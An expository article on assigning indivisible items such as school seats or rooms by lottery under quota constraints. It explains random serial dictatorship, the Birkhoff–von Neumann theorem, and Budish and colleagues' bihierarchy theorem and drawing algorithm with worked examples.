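# Assigning indivisible items by lottery under constraints

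## Assigning indivisible items by lottery

Random assignment is the distribution of indivisible items, such as dormitory rooms or seats in a course, by lottery among people who do not pay for them. Lotteries break ties between applicants to popular public schools, ration offices and parking spaces among employees, and select citizens for jury duty. In 1901 the United States government used a lottery to distribute land in Oklahoma. Budish, Che and colleagues (2013) collect these cases in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* and explain that lotteries are used because, when items are indivisible and payments are limited or ruled out, almost any other assignment looks lopsided and unfair.

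Prices usually determine who gets scarce goods, but many people object to putting a price on some goods, such as human organs, and prices favour the wealthy over the deserving. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) pioneered the theory of allocation without money in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*. They took the ban on money as given and asked how well an institution could do without it. The institution also faces limits on who may get what. A school has a certain number of seats, its district may cap the number of pupils from one neighbourhood, and a student cannot take two courses that meet at the same time.

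### Fairness before and after the draw

Suppose two people want the same item. Under any rule for assigning it, one of them must go without and will envy the other. If a coin toss decides, each has a one-half chance of getting the item, and neither would swap chances with the other before the toss. Economists judge a lottery both *ex ante*, before the draw, and *ex post*, by the assignment it produces. An assignment is envy-free ex ante if no agent (participant) prefers another agent's lottery to her own. It is envy-free ex post if no agent prefers another's bundle, the set of items the other receives, to her own. The coin toss is therefore envy-free ex ante but not ex post.

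With many items, fairness ex ante is a weak safeguard by itself. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020) has the extreme case: pick one agent at random and give her everything. All agents hold the same lottery, so nobody envies anybody beforehand, and afterwards one person owns the lot. Since some envy ex post is unavoidable, the usual standard is a weaker one, envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1. Whenever one agent envies another's bundle, removing some single item from that bundle must end the envy. Budish (2008), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, called the same condition "envy bounded by a single good" and illustrated it with two diamonds, one big and one small, and two rocks, one pretty and one ugly:

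- Ann gets the big diamond and the ugly rock, Bob the small diamond and the pretty rock. Bob may envy Ann, but not once the big diamond is gone from her bundle, so EF1 holds.
- Ann gets both diamonds, Bob both rocks. Take away either diamond and Bob still envies her, so EF1 fails.

When each agent gets at most one item, every allocation satisfies EF1, because removing that item leaves nothing to envy. Even a rule that always gave a single item to Bob would satisfy it. Kavitha, Panchapakesan and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* to argue for a lottery in addition to the ex post standard.

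### Tables, quotas and lotteries

The theory works with tables that have a row for each agent and a column for each item. A *pure assignment* is a table of whole numbers: the entry $x_{ia}$ is the number of units of item $a$ that agent $i$ actually receives, most often 0 or 1. A *constraint set* $S$ is any set of agent-item pairs, that is, any set of cells in the table. It comes with a *quota*, a whole-number floor $\underline{q}_S$ and ceiling $\overline{q}_S$ on the total within it:

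$$\underline{q}_S \;\le\; \sum_{(i,a)\in S} x_{ia} \;\le\; \overline{q}_S .$$

Budish and colleagues illustrate this with four students and three schools, here A, B and C. Each student must get exactly one school. School A has two seats, and schools B and C have one each. School A must also admit exactly one of students 1 and 2. Each rule is a quota on a set of cells. The quota for student 1 covers her whole row, with floor and ceiling 1. The quota for school A's seats covers its whole column, with floor and ceiling 2. The group quota covers only the top two cells of column A, with floor and ceiling 1. Each single cell has floor 0 and ceiling 1.

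An *expected assignment* is a table of the same shape that may hold fractions. Each entry gives the probability that the agent receives the item, or the expected number of units where she can have several. Budish and colleagues take this one:

| | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Student 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Student 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

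The rows sum to one, the columns sum to two, one and one, and the top two cells of column A sum to one, so the table meets every quota on average. Each entry is a *marginal probability*: the chance of one event, such as student 1 going to school A, with no information about how that event is correlated with the others. The correlations matter a great deal. If every student drew a school separately, using the probabilities in her own row, students 1 and 2 would both land in school A a quarter of the time, and for another quarter of the time neither would. Both outcomes break the group rule. The draw has to be a joint one, and here a lottery over three pure assignments does the job:

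| Probability | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | B | A | C |
| 0.3 | C | A | A | B |
| 0.2 | B | A | C | A |

Student 3, for instance, goes to school A in the top two rows, which have total probability 0.8, as the expected assignment requires. In every row, school A takes two students, exactly one of whom is student 1 or student 2.

An expected assignment $X$ is *implementable* if some lottery of this kind produces it. Formally, there must be positive weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ that sum to one, and pure assignments $\overline{X}_1,\dots,\overline{X}_K$ that each satisfy all the quotas, with

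$$X = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \overline{X}_k .$$

If every assignment in the lottery satisfies a quota, their average does too, so a table that breaks a quota is never implementable. It is much less obvious whether every table that satisfies the quotas is implementable. Sometimes more than one lottery implements the same table. With the diamonds and rocks, Ann and Bob could toss a coin for both diamonds, or for the big diamond and the ugly rock. Either way, each has a one-half chance of getting each item, but only the second coin toss guarantees EF1.

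### Random serial dictatorship

Most institutions that use lotteries put the agents in a uniformly random order and let each in turn take her favourite remaining item, without ever writing down such a table. Economists call this random serial dictatorship, or random priority. It is among the most common ways to assign dormitory rooms, according to Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*. Organisers also use it for oversubscribed tickets to shows and games.

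Random serial dictatorship needs only *ordinal* preferences, a ranking of the items by each agent. *Cardinal* preferences also attach a number to each item, so an agent can report that she likes her top choice twice as much as the next. When each agent gets at most one item, random serial dictatorship has three attractive properties. It is strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting her ranking. She cannot influence her place in the order, and when her turn comes, a true ranking gets her the best item left. It is efficient ex post, meaning that no other pure assignment would make someone better off than the one drawn without making someone else worse off. Agents with identical rankings also receive identical lotteries. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, proved that only random serial dictatorship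 has all three properties when there are two or three agents, and also when four agents share four items. In every larger market, other mechanisms have them too.

The procedure is not envy-free ex ante, even though everyone has the same chance of every place in the order. The economists Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed this in 2001, though Budish wrote in passing in a 2008 draft that the procedure is envy-free. In the version of the example that Connor and colleagues give, Ann ranks three items a, b, c, Bob ranks them b, a, c, and Carl ranks them a, c, b. Over the six possible orders, Ann gets a three times, b once and c twice, while Bob gets b five times and c once. If a is worth 1 to Ann, b almost as much and c nothing, then her own lottery is worth about 4/6 to her and Bob's about 5/6. Bob's lottery is better for her because Carl competes with her for a, while Bob usually has no competition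 for b. Connor and colleagues proved that a person can never value someone else's lottery at more than √2 (about 1.41) times their own, and examples from earlier work come arbitrarily close to that ratio.

The more serious defect is waste. Budish and colleagues adapt an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin with four agents and two items, a and b, one unit of each. Agents 1 and 2 prefer a to b, agents 3 and 4 prefer b to a, and all of them prefer either item to nothing. Consider agent 1. With probability 1/4 she chooses first and takes a. With probability 1/4 she chooses second, and then everything depends on who went before her. One time in three it was agent 2, who took a and left her b; otherwise it was agent 3 or 4, who took b and left her a. If she comes third or fourth she gets nothing. Her chance of a is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, and her chance of b is 1/12. The same sums for the others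 give:

| | a | b | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/2 |

Each agent has a 1/12 chance of getting the item she likes less. If agents 1 and 2 traded their chances of b for agents 3 and 4's chances of a, each agent would have a one-half chance of her favourite and a one-half chance of nothing. All four would be better off, however strong or weak their preferences. The new arrangement takes two coin tosses, one between agents 1 and 2 for a and one between agents 3 and 4 for b.

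This does not contradict efficiency ex post. When agents 1 and 2 choose first, one of them gets b, and agents 3 and 4 have nothing to offer for it. When agents 3 and 4 choose first, one of them gets a. The profitable trade is between these two outcomes, so it is impossible after the draw, when only one of them has occurred.

Lotteries can be compared using only agents' rankings. For a given agent, one lottery *stochastically dominates* another if, for every item, it gives her at least as large a chance of getting that item or something she ranks above it. She then likes it at least as much under any utilities that fit her ranking. An expected assignment is *ordinally efficient* if no other expected assignment that meets the quotas is at least as good in this sense for everyone and better for someone. Random serial dictatorship is not ordinally efficient in the four-agent example. *Two New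 Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (Mennle and Seuken, 2016) restates Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem that, with four or more agents and an equal number of items, no mechanism is strategy-proof and ordinally efficient while treating agents with the same ranking alike.

### Fixing the probabilities first

When people differ in the strength of their preferences, an ordinally efficient lottery can still miss possible gains. Hylland and Zeckhauser imagine three people and three jobs, A, B and C. Two of the people value the jobs at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. Their rankings are identical, so random serial dictatorship gives each person a one-third chance of each job, with expected utilities of 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. If the third person instead gets job B and the other two toss a coin for A, with the loser taking C, expected utilities rise to 50,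 50 and 80. Rankings alone are not enough to identify this gain, because when everyone ranks the jobs alike, a better chance of A for one person means a worse chance of A for another.

Hylland and Zeckhauser, and later Bogomolnaia and Moulin, therefore reversed the procedure. They first choose the table of probabilities directly, so that it is efficient and fair ex ante, and then draw a pure assignment that matches it. Hylland and Zeckhauser use a simulated market in which agents spend budgets of artificial money on probability shares. Bogomolnaia and Moulin let agents "eat" shares of their favourite remaining items at equal speed, which requires only their rankings.

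Hylland and Zeckhauser found the remaining step, the draw, "surprisingly difficult". Separate lotteries for each person could put two people in one job and leave another empty. They worked out their own procedure, and readers of a preliminary draft then pointed them to an existing theorem, which Birkhoff had proved in 1946 and von Neumann in 1953. By the *Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem*, every square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to one is a weighted average of one-to-one assignments, which are tables of zeros and ones with a single one in every row and column.

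For example, suppose agent 1 has a half chance each of items a and b, agent 2 of a and c, and agent 3 of b and c. Three separate coin tosses would give item a to both agents 1 and 2 a quarter of the time. A single toss avoids any clash. On heads, agents 1, 2 and 3 get a, c and b, and on tails they get b, a and c. By the theorem, such a lottery exists for every table of this kind, whatever its size or fractions. Hylland and Zeckhauser note that the theorem extends directly to positions with several places each.

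With one item per person, a designer can choose whichever probabilities seem best and know that a lottery can deliver them. This guarantee covers only row and column totals. It does not cover group rules like the one at school A, programmes that share a building, or students who want five courses with no two at the same hour. Budish and colleagues set out to extend the method to such problems, and their answer depends on how the constraint sets overlap. The four-student example had a suitable lottery despite its group rule, which raises the general question of which tables of probabilities a lottery can carry out.

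## Which constraints let every expected assignment be carried out

A designer usually wants to know in advance that a lottery will exist, rather than test each table of probabilities as it comes up. A school district, for example, settles its rules on neighbourhood balance and shared buildings before it knows how many seats each school will have or how families will rank the schools. Budish and colleagues therefore study the constraints separately from the quotas. They call the collection of all constraint sets in a problem its *constraint structure*, which always includes every single cell of the table. A structure is *universally implementable* if, whatever whole numbers the designer chooses as quotas, every expected assignment that satisfies them is implementable.

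Whether a constraint structure lets every expected assignment be carried out depends on how its sets overlap. Two sets *cross* if they share a cell and each also has a cell that the other lacks. A *hierarchy* is a family of sets in which no two cross, so any two are nested or disjoint. A *bihierarchy* is a family that splits into two hierarchies. In the example with four students and three schools, student 1's row crosses school A's column, so the structure is not a hierarchy. It is a bihierarchy because the rows form one hierarchy and the columns form the other, together with the group rule for students 1 and 2, which lies inside column A. Single cells never cross anything and can go in either hierarchy.

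The main theorem of Budish and colleagues is that every bihierarchy is universally implementable. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem is the special case in which one hierarchy contains only rows and the other only columns. In an earlier working paper, *Implementing Random Assignments*, Budish, Che and colleagues write that several extensions of that theorem published between 1974 and 1986 are also special cases.

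### Everyday rules that fit

When the structure contains all rows and columns, a set can belong to a bihierarchy only if it has one of a few shapes:

| Shape of the set | Example | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| A row or part of a row | One student's courses, or only her finance courses | Agents |
| Several whole rows | All courses taken by students of one degree | Agents |
| A column or part of a column | One school's seats, or only those for one neighbourhood | Items |
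| Several whole columns | All programmes in one building | Items |

Sets on the same side must be nested or disjoint, but sets on opposite sides may overlap in any way. Most familiar rules meet this condition. Seoul limits the share of a school's seats that go to applicants from outside the district. New York's "Educational Option" schools must take 16 per cent of their students from above grade level in reading, 68 per cent from grade level and 16 per cent from below. These groups are disjoint parts of a column. Nested limits also work. For example, a school could be limited to 50 students from district one, 50 from district two and 80 from the two together.

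A limit on programmes that share a building covers several whole columns. For example, two programmes might each have a ceiling of 100 students in a building that holds 150, so that their sizes can follow demand. This limit is compatible with group quotas, because each group quota covers part of a single column, which lies either entirely inside the block of columns or entirely outside it. Agents can have limits too. A student may want at most two finance courses, at most three marketing courses and at most four across the two subjects. A ceiling of zero on one cell rules out a single pairing, such as an organ and a patient with incompatible blood types.

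Minimums fit too, because every quota has a floor as well as a ceiling, but the way they are written matters. Suppose ten students each get one of schools A, B and C, and A and B must each admit at least one student. These minimums are floors on two columns. A designer could express the same rules as ceilings, with at most nine students in B and C together and at most nine in A and C together. These two sets overlap in column C without either containing the other, and both cross every student's row in the same way, so the constraints can't be split into two hierarchies. *Random Matching with Minimums* (2026) has a general version of this problem, in which minimums translate into ceilings on sets of items, but those sets do not form a bihierarchy.

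### Rules that clash

Suppose a business school offers a finance and a marketing course in each of two time slots, f1 and m1 in the first and f2 and m2 in the second. A student can attend only one course per slot, which puts a ceiling of one on {f1, m1} and on {f2, m2}. The school also allows only one course per subject, which puts a ceiling of one on {f1, f2} and on {m1, m2}. Either rule alone fits a bihierarchy, but the two together do not. For any one student, {f1, m1} and {f1, f2} cross, since they share only f1. Moving one of them to the items' side does not help, because that side already contains column f1, which crosses both sets when there are two or more students. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026) note in *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* that three sets that all cross one another can never belong to a bihierarchy, since two of them would have to share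 a hierarchy.

Group quotas have the same weakness. If a school caps the number of boys and also the number of students from one district, the two sets cross when some boys live in that district and others do not. Budish and colleagues show that a lottery can limit the violation from one such overlap to one student over quota, a compromise covered in a later section. A joint cap on the places that one neighbourhood's children take at two particular schools is also outside the permitted shapes if there are other schools and other children, because it covers a rectangle in the table that crosses both rows and columns.

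### Why two hierarchies are enough

The proof of the theorem starts from a bihierarchy, a choice of whole-number quotas and an expected assignment $X$ that satisfies them. Let $x_S$ be the total that $X$ places in the set $S$, and write $\lfloor x_S \rfloor$ and $\lceil x_S \rceil$ for that total rounded down and up. A whole-number floor that does not exceed $x_S$ cannot exceed $\lfloor x_S \rfloor$ either, and the same reasoning applies to ceilings. Hence

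$$\underline{q}_S \;\le\; \lfloor x_S \rfloor \;\le\; x_S \;\le\; \lceil x_S \rceil \;\le\; \overline{q}_S .$$

Now collect all tables $X'$, including fractional ones, whose totals lie between the rounded values:

$$P = \Big\{\, X' \;:\; \lfloor x_S \rfloor \le \sum_{(i,a)\in S} x'_{ia} \le \lceil x_S \rceil \ \text{ for every constraint set } S \,\Big\}.$$

The table $X$ belongs to $P$, and every table in $P$ satisfies the original quotas.

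This collection, $P$, is a bounded polytope, the counterpart of a polygon in many dimensions. It is bounded because every single cell is a constraint set, so no entry can vary by more than one within $P$. Every point of $P$, including $X$, is therefore a weighted average of its corners. If every corner is a table of whole numbers, the theorem follows, because the corners are then pure assignments that satisfy the quotas, and the weights are the probabilities of a lottery whose average is $X$.

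At a corner, enough of the inequalities hold exactly to determine every entry. They give a system with as many equations as there are cells and exactly one solution. Each equation sets the total of some constraint set equal to a whole number. The coefficients come from the structure's *incidence matrix*, which has a row for each constraint set, a column for each cell, and a 1 where the set contains the cell and a 0 elsewhere. By Cramer's rule, each entry of the solution is a ratio of two determinants. The numerator is a whole number because its matrix contains only whole numbers. The denominator is the determinant of a square matrix of zeros and ones. If it is 1 or −1, the entry is a whole number.

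A matrix is *totally unimodular* if every square matrix obtainable from it by deleting rows and columns has determinant −1, 0 or 1. Total unimodularity guarantees whole-number corners because the system at a corner has a single solution, so its determinant is −1 or 1. Hoffman and Kruskal proved this result in *Integral Boundary Points of Convex Polyhedra* (1956, reprinted in 2010). *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* by Ma, Tao and Wang (2026) gives the short argument by Cramer's rule.

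It remains to show that the incidence matrix of a bihierarchy is totally unimodular. Edmonds proved this in 1970, and Budish, Che and colleagues (2012) give an independent proof in *Online Appendices for Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*. Their proof uses a 1962 test by Ghouila-Houri. The matrix is totally unimodular if, for every selection of constraint sets, each selected set can be coloured red or blue so that the numbers of red and blue sets containing each cell differ by at most one.

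In the first hierarchy, the outermost chosen sets are blue, the next layer inwards is red, and the colours keep alternating. The chosen sets that contain a given cell form a nested chain whose colours alternate starting with blue, so the cell lies in as many blue sets as red ones, or in one more blue. The second hierarchy starts with red, so there each cell lies in equally many sets of both colours or in one more red. Across both hierarchies, the numbers of blue and red sets containing a cell therefore differ by at most one. The starting colours must be opposite, because if both hierarchies started with blue, a cell in only one chosen row and one chosen column would lie in two blue sets and no red ones. With three hierarchies, two would have to start with the same colour, and the argument would fail.

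The proof does not require entries to lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can receive several units of an item, and a negative entry can represent something an agent gives up, such as a sitting tenant's old room. The proof shows only that a lottery exists, and Budish and his co-authors supply a fast algorithm for making the draw.

### Every total stays within rounding

Each pure assignment in this proof's lottery is a corner of $P$, so every constraint total in it equals the expected total rounded up or down. For example, if the table gives a school an expected 31.4 students from one neighbourhood, every possible draw sends it 31 or 32, even if its quota allows up to 50. Budish and colleagues call this the Rounding Theorem, and it is the main result of their working paper. It is equivalent to universal implementability, since the designer can choose the rounded totals as her quotas.

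For example, two sports leagues have nine teams each, and every team must play 15 games against the other league. If the planner treats all opponents alike, each pair should meet 15/9 ≈ 1.67 times, which is impossible in a single schedule. With rows, columns and single cells as constraint sets, every draw gives each team exactly 15 games and each pair one or two meetings. Budish and colleagues suggest also requiring at least four games against each of the top, middle and bottom three teams of the other league. These trios are parts of rows and columns, so they can be added as constraint sets. Because the expected number of games against each trio is exactly five, every team then plays each trio exactly five times.

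The argument doesn't depend on agents or items, and Budish and colleagues also state the result for any finite collection of quantities and sets drawn from it. *Federated Assemblies* (2024) uses this general form to round a list of expected values to whole numbers. Each value stays the same on average, and each total in a bihierarchy is rounded up or down to a whole number. A designer can also add sets that no rule requires, to keep each draw close to the average. Ma and colleagues do this in a lottery that first reserves high-value goods for some agents and then compensates the others with goods they value less. The added sets limit how many of the less popular goods the reservations can use up in any one draw.

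### When rounding is impossible

The smallest failure has two agents, two items and three constraint sets. Each set has a quota of exactly one:

- the row of agent 1, which contains (1, a) and (1, b)
- the column of item a, which contains (1, a) and (2, a)
- the diagonal, which contains (1, b) and (2, a)

The expected assignment is

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The expected assignment $X$ satisfies all three quotas, but no lottery over pure assignments can implement it. Some pure assignment in the lottery would have to give item a to agent 1. The row quota then rules out giving her item b, so the diagonal quota requires agent 2 to get item a, and column a contains two units instead of one. In fact, no whole-number table satisfies all three quotas. Adding the three totals counts each of the three cells twice, so the sum is even for whole numbers, but the quotas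 require a sum of 3. In the incidence matrix, these three sets and cells form a square submatrix with determinant −2, and dividing by this determinant produces the halves in $X$.

The counting argument also works for longer chains. An *odd cycle* is a sequence of constraint sets $S_1, \dots, S_l$, with $l$ odd, and cells $s_1, \dots, s_l$ such that $s_1$ lies in $S_1$ and $S_2$, $s_2$ lies in $S_2$ and $S_3$, and so on until $s_l$, which lies in $S_l$ and $S_1$. Each of these cells must lie in no other set of the sequence. Budish and colleagues prove that a structure with an odd cycle is never universally implementable. Suppose each of the cells $s_1, \dots, s_l$ contains one half and every other cell contains zero. Each set in the cycle then contains exactly two of the halves, so its total is one. Suppose also that the quota is one for each set in the cycle and zero for every other cell.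 In a whole-number table that met these quotas, the $l$ totals would add up to $l$, which is odd. But that sum counts each of the cells $s_1, \dots, s_l$ twice and all other cells are zero, so it must be even.

This also explains why the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem holds for row and column constraints. Two rows never share a cell, and neither do two columns, so any closed chain alternates between rows and columns and has an even number of sets.

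The course rules do contain an odd cycle, and it has five sets. Ann may take at most one course per time slot and one per subject, Bob has room for only one course, and m1 and f2 have a single seat each. Consider this expected assignment:

| | f1 | m1 | f2 | m2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Five expected totals equal one: Ann's courses in the first slot, her finance courses, Bob's courses, the students in f2 and the students in m1. None of these totals may ever exceed one, so each must equal one in every draw. If Ann gets f1, her limits rule out m1 and f2, so both must go to Bob, who can take only one. If she does not get f1, she must get both m1 and f2, which leaves Bob with nothing. Either way, one of the totals is not one, so no lottery can carry out this expected assignment.

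A structure that fails the test may still work for particular tables. If Ann and Bob each have a one-half chance of each of the four courses, and Bob has room for two, a coin toss can decide which of them takes f1 and m2 and which takes m1 and f2. Both rules hold either way. Outside a bihierarchy, however, the designer has no general guarantee and must check her particular table.

### When a bihierarchy is necessary

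Most assignment problems have a quota for every agent and every item, so the structure includes all rows and columns. Budish and colleagues prove that a bihierarchy is then necessary as well as sufficient. If the structure is not a bihierarchy, then for some whole-number quotas there is a table that satisfies them but that no lottery can carry out.

The proof by Budish and colleagues, in the appendices, finds an odd cycle in every structure that is not a bihierarchy. Suppose a set contains (1, a) and (2, b) but not (1, b). Then the set, row 1 and column b form a cycle of three, because the set meets the row in (1, a), the row meets the column in (1, b), and the column meets the set in (2, b). Only rectangles avoid such cycles, meaning sets that pair each agent in some group with each item in some group. A rectangle with at least two agents and two items that leaves out at least one agent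 and one item forms a cycle of five with two rows and two columns. The joint cap on one neighbourhood's places at two schools applies to a set of this kind.

The remaining shapes are those in the table of everyday rules. With these shapes, an expected assignment can be impossible to carry out only if two sets on the same side cross. Two crossing parts of one row give a cycle of five, as in Ann's case, and so do two crossing groups in one column. Two crossing blocks of whole rows form a cycle of three with any column, and two crossing blocks of whole columns form one with any row. If no two sets on the same side cross, each side is a hierarchy.

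Without all the rows and columns, the condition can be stricter than it needs to be. Budish and colleagues give an example with two agents, two items and three sets, each with a quota of one:

$$\{(1,a),(1,b)\},\quad \{(1,a),(2,a)\},\quad \{(1,a),(2,b)\}.$$

All three sets cross one another, so they do not form a bihierarchy. If (1, a) has probability $s$, the quotas force each of the other three cells to have probability $1-s$. A lottery can still carry out any such table. With probability $s$, agent 1 gets item a and nobody gets anything else. With probability $1-s$, agent 1 gets item b and agent 2 gets both items. Because the incidence matrix is totally unimodular, a lottery can also carry out every table that satisfies any other choice of quotas.

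Adding a fourth set that contains all four cells, with a quota of two, makes some expected assignments impossible to carry out. The table with 0.5 in every cell satisfies all four quotas, but the first three sets allow only the two outcomes just described, which contain one unit and three units in total, never two. This structure has no odd cycle, because each cell of a cycle must lie in exactly two of its sets, whereas the three original sets share only the cell (1, a), which lies in all of them, and the fourth set contains every cell. The absence of odd cycles is therefore necessary for universal implementability but not sufficient. The exact condition for an arbitrary structure is total unimodularity, because the result of Hoffman and Kruskal also holds in the opposite direction when the quotas may be any whole numbers. The structure here fails that condition because its four sets and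 four cells form a matrix with determinant 2.

### Three-sided assignment and roommates

Some problems match more than two kinds of thing, so they do not fit in a table of agents and items. A city might assign each child both a school and an after-school programme, which makes each cell a triple of child, school and programme. Other examples, from Echenique and colleagues, are housing with parking and lectures with laboratory sections. Each natural constraint set contains all triples that share a particular child, school or programme. Budish and colleagues prove that this structure is never universally implementable if there are at least two children, two schools and two programmes.

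Three sets are enough for an odd cycle: the triples with Ann, those with North School and those with the music programme. Let each of these triples have probability one half:

- Ann, North School, sport, which lies in Ann's set and North School's
- Bob, North School, music, which lies in North School's set and the music programme's
- Ann, South School, music, which lies in the music programme's set and Ann's

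On average, Ann gets one place, and North School and the music programme are exactly full if they have one place each. But any two of the triples conflict over Ann, North School or music, so at most one triple can occur in any draw. The table requires one and a half on average, so no lottery can carry it out.

Jobs with different contract terms fit a bihierarchy. For example, if a hospital can hire a doctor for a research post or a clinical one, the designer can treat each combination of hospital and post as a separate item. The hospital's total capacity is then a ceiling on several columns. Although each assignment involves a doctor, a hospital and a post, there is no quota on research posts across all hospitals, so the problem lacks the third family of sets that would make it three-sided.

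In the roommate problem, any agent can share with any other. The cells are unordered pairs of agents, plus a cell for each agent staying alone, and each agent's constraint set contains all the cells that include her. With three agents, Ann, Bob and Carl, the three sets form an odd cycle, because Ann's and Bob's sets share the pair Ann–Bob, Bob's and Carl's share Bob–Carl, and Carl's and Ann's share Ann–Carl. If each pair has probability one half, each agent's probabilities of having a roommate add up to one, but every draw leaves somebody alone. Budish and colleagues conclude that no roommate problem with three or more agents is universally implementable. The same problem arises in paired kidney exchange, in which two patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Three such patient–donor pairs may all be compatible with one another, and an expected assignment may give each patient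 a kidney from each of the other two donors with probability one half. Each patient's probabilities then add up to one, but only one swap can take place, so one patient gets no transplant.

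## How an assignment is drawn from the probabilities

A district whose rules form a bihierarchy still has to turn its table of probabilities into one assignment. The simplest method, drawing a school for each student separately and starting again whenever a quota fails, distorts the probabilities. In the example with four students and three schools, only 19 per cent of such draws meet every quota, and discarding the rest raises student 3's chance of school A from 0.8 to about 0.93. Srinivasan (2001), in *Distributions on level-sets with applications to approximation algorithms*, pointed out the same flaw in a simpler problem, where a fixed number of people must win and each has a given chance.

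Budish and colleagues adjust the whole table of probabilities in a series of random steps, using an algorithm that Tomomi Matsui and Akihisa Tamura suggested to them. Each step leaves every probability unchanged on average and brings the table closer to a pure assignment.

### One step

Suppose student 1's chance of school A rises by some amount and her chance of school B falls by the same amount, while student 2's chances change by that amount in the opposite directions. Each student's total probability stays the same, and so does each school's. The group rule for school A still holds, because student 1's gain there equals student 2's loss.

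This shift can go 0.2 in one direction, until student 1 has no chance of B, or 0.5 in the other, until student 2 is certain of A. The rows for students 3 and 4 do not change.

| | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 now | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Student 2 now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Student 1 after a shift of 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Student 2 after a shift of 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
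| Student 1 after a shift of 0.5 the other way | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Student 2 after a shift of 0.5 the other way | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm now picks one of the two ends at random, the nearer one with probability 5/7 and the farther one with probability 2/7. These weights make the average shift zero, since 5/7 × 0.2 = 2/7 × 0.5. Student 1's chance of A therefore stays at 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5, and her chance of B stays at 2/7 × 0.7 = 0.2. Student 2's chances also stay the same, at 5/7 × 0.3 + 2/7 × 1 = 0.5 for A and 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5 for B. The two students' chances of A add up to one at both ends, as the group quota requires. In general, if the table can move by α one way and β the other, the algorithm chooses the first end with probability β/(α + β).

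### Finding a safe direction

Some shifts of this kind would break a quota. Moving probability between students 1 and 3 and schools A and C keeps every row and column total the same, but it changes the group's total at school A because student 3 is outside the group.

To find a safe direction, Budish and colleagues represent the table as water flowing through a network of pipes. The water runs through the sets of one hierarchy, from larger to smaller, until it reaches the single cells. It then runs through the sets of the other hierarchy, from smaller to larger, and leaves the network. The flow in each pipe equals the expected total of a cell or a set, and the flow into every junction equals the flow out.

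The search starts in any pipe with a fractional flow. The next junction must have another fractional pipe, because one fractional flow cannot balance against whole numbers alone. Following fractional pipes eventually leads back to a junction already visited, which completes a cycle. The algorithm then raises the flow in the pipes the cycle follows downstream and lowers it equally in those it follows upstream, so every junction stays in balance. Totals that are already whole cannot change, since their pipes are never part of the cycle. Fractional totals may change, but the shift stops as soon as one of them becomes whole.

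In the example, the group total at school A is exactly one, so no cycle can use the pipe between the group and the rest of the column. A cycle that enters the group through student 1 must therefore leave through student 2. Each cell is a pipe with two ends, one for each hierarchy, so the network cannot include a third hierarchy.

### Why the draw ends

Every step makes at least one more total whole, and no later step undoes it. The four-student table starts with ten fractional cells, and all its other totals are whole, so the draw takes at most ten steps, though three are enough. The second step can shift probability between students 3 and 4 and schools A and C, again by 0.2 one way or 0.5 the other. After that, only one cycle remains, and the third step makes every cell whole.

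If the nearer end comes up in both of the first two steps, for example, student 3 is certain to get school A. Students 1, 2 and 4 then each have a 0.7 chance of one school and a 0.3 chance of another. The last step assigns students 1, 2, 3 and 4 to A, B, A and C respectively with probability 0.7, or to C, A, A and B with probability 0.3.

Budish and colleagues show that the work of drawing an assignment grows at most with the square of the number of fractional flows, but large problems can still be slow. In *Dependent Rounding Speedups and Applications*, Wrona (2024) found that a direct implementation of a closely related method takes time at least cubic in the number of agents and items, and reduced the running time by several orders of magnitude.

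### Drawing once or listing the whole lottery

The algorithm draws one assignment, which is enough to assign the students, without listing every assignment in the lottery and its probability. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2021) argue in *A pessimist's approach to one-sided matching* that the complete list makes the procedure more transparent. Following both possible outcomes of every step would produce a list, but the number of branches can double each time.

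Their own method is faster. It picks one pure assignment that matches every total in the table that is a whole number, then moves the table directly away from that assignment until another total becomes a whole number. The original table is a weighted average of the assignment and the new table, so the method records the assignment with its weight and repeats on the new table. The list of recorded assignments is never longer than the number of constraint sets.

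Suppose the first assignment sends students 1 to 4 to A, B, A and C. The table can move away from it until student 1's chance of A reaches zero, which gives the assignment a weight of 0.5 and leaves this table:

| | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Student 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Student 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The two remaining assignments are C, A, A, B with probability 0.6 and B, A, C, A with probability 0.4. Halving these probabilities gives 0.3 and 0.2, which completes the three-assignment lottery of Budish and colleagues.

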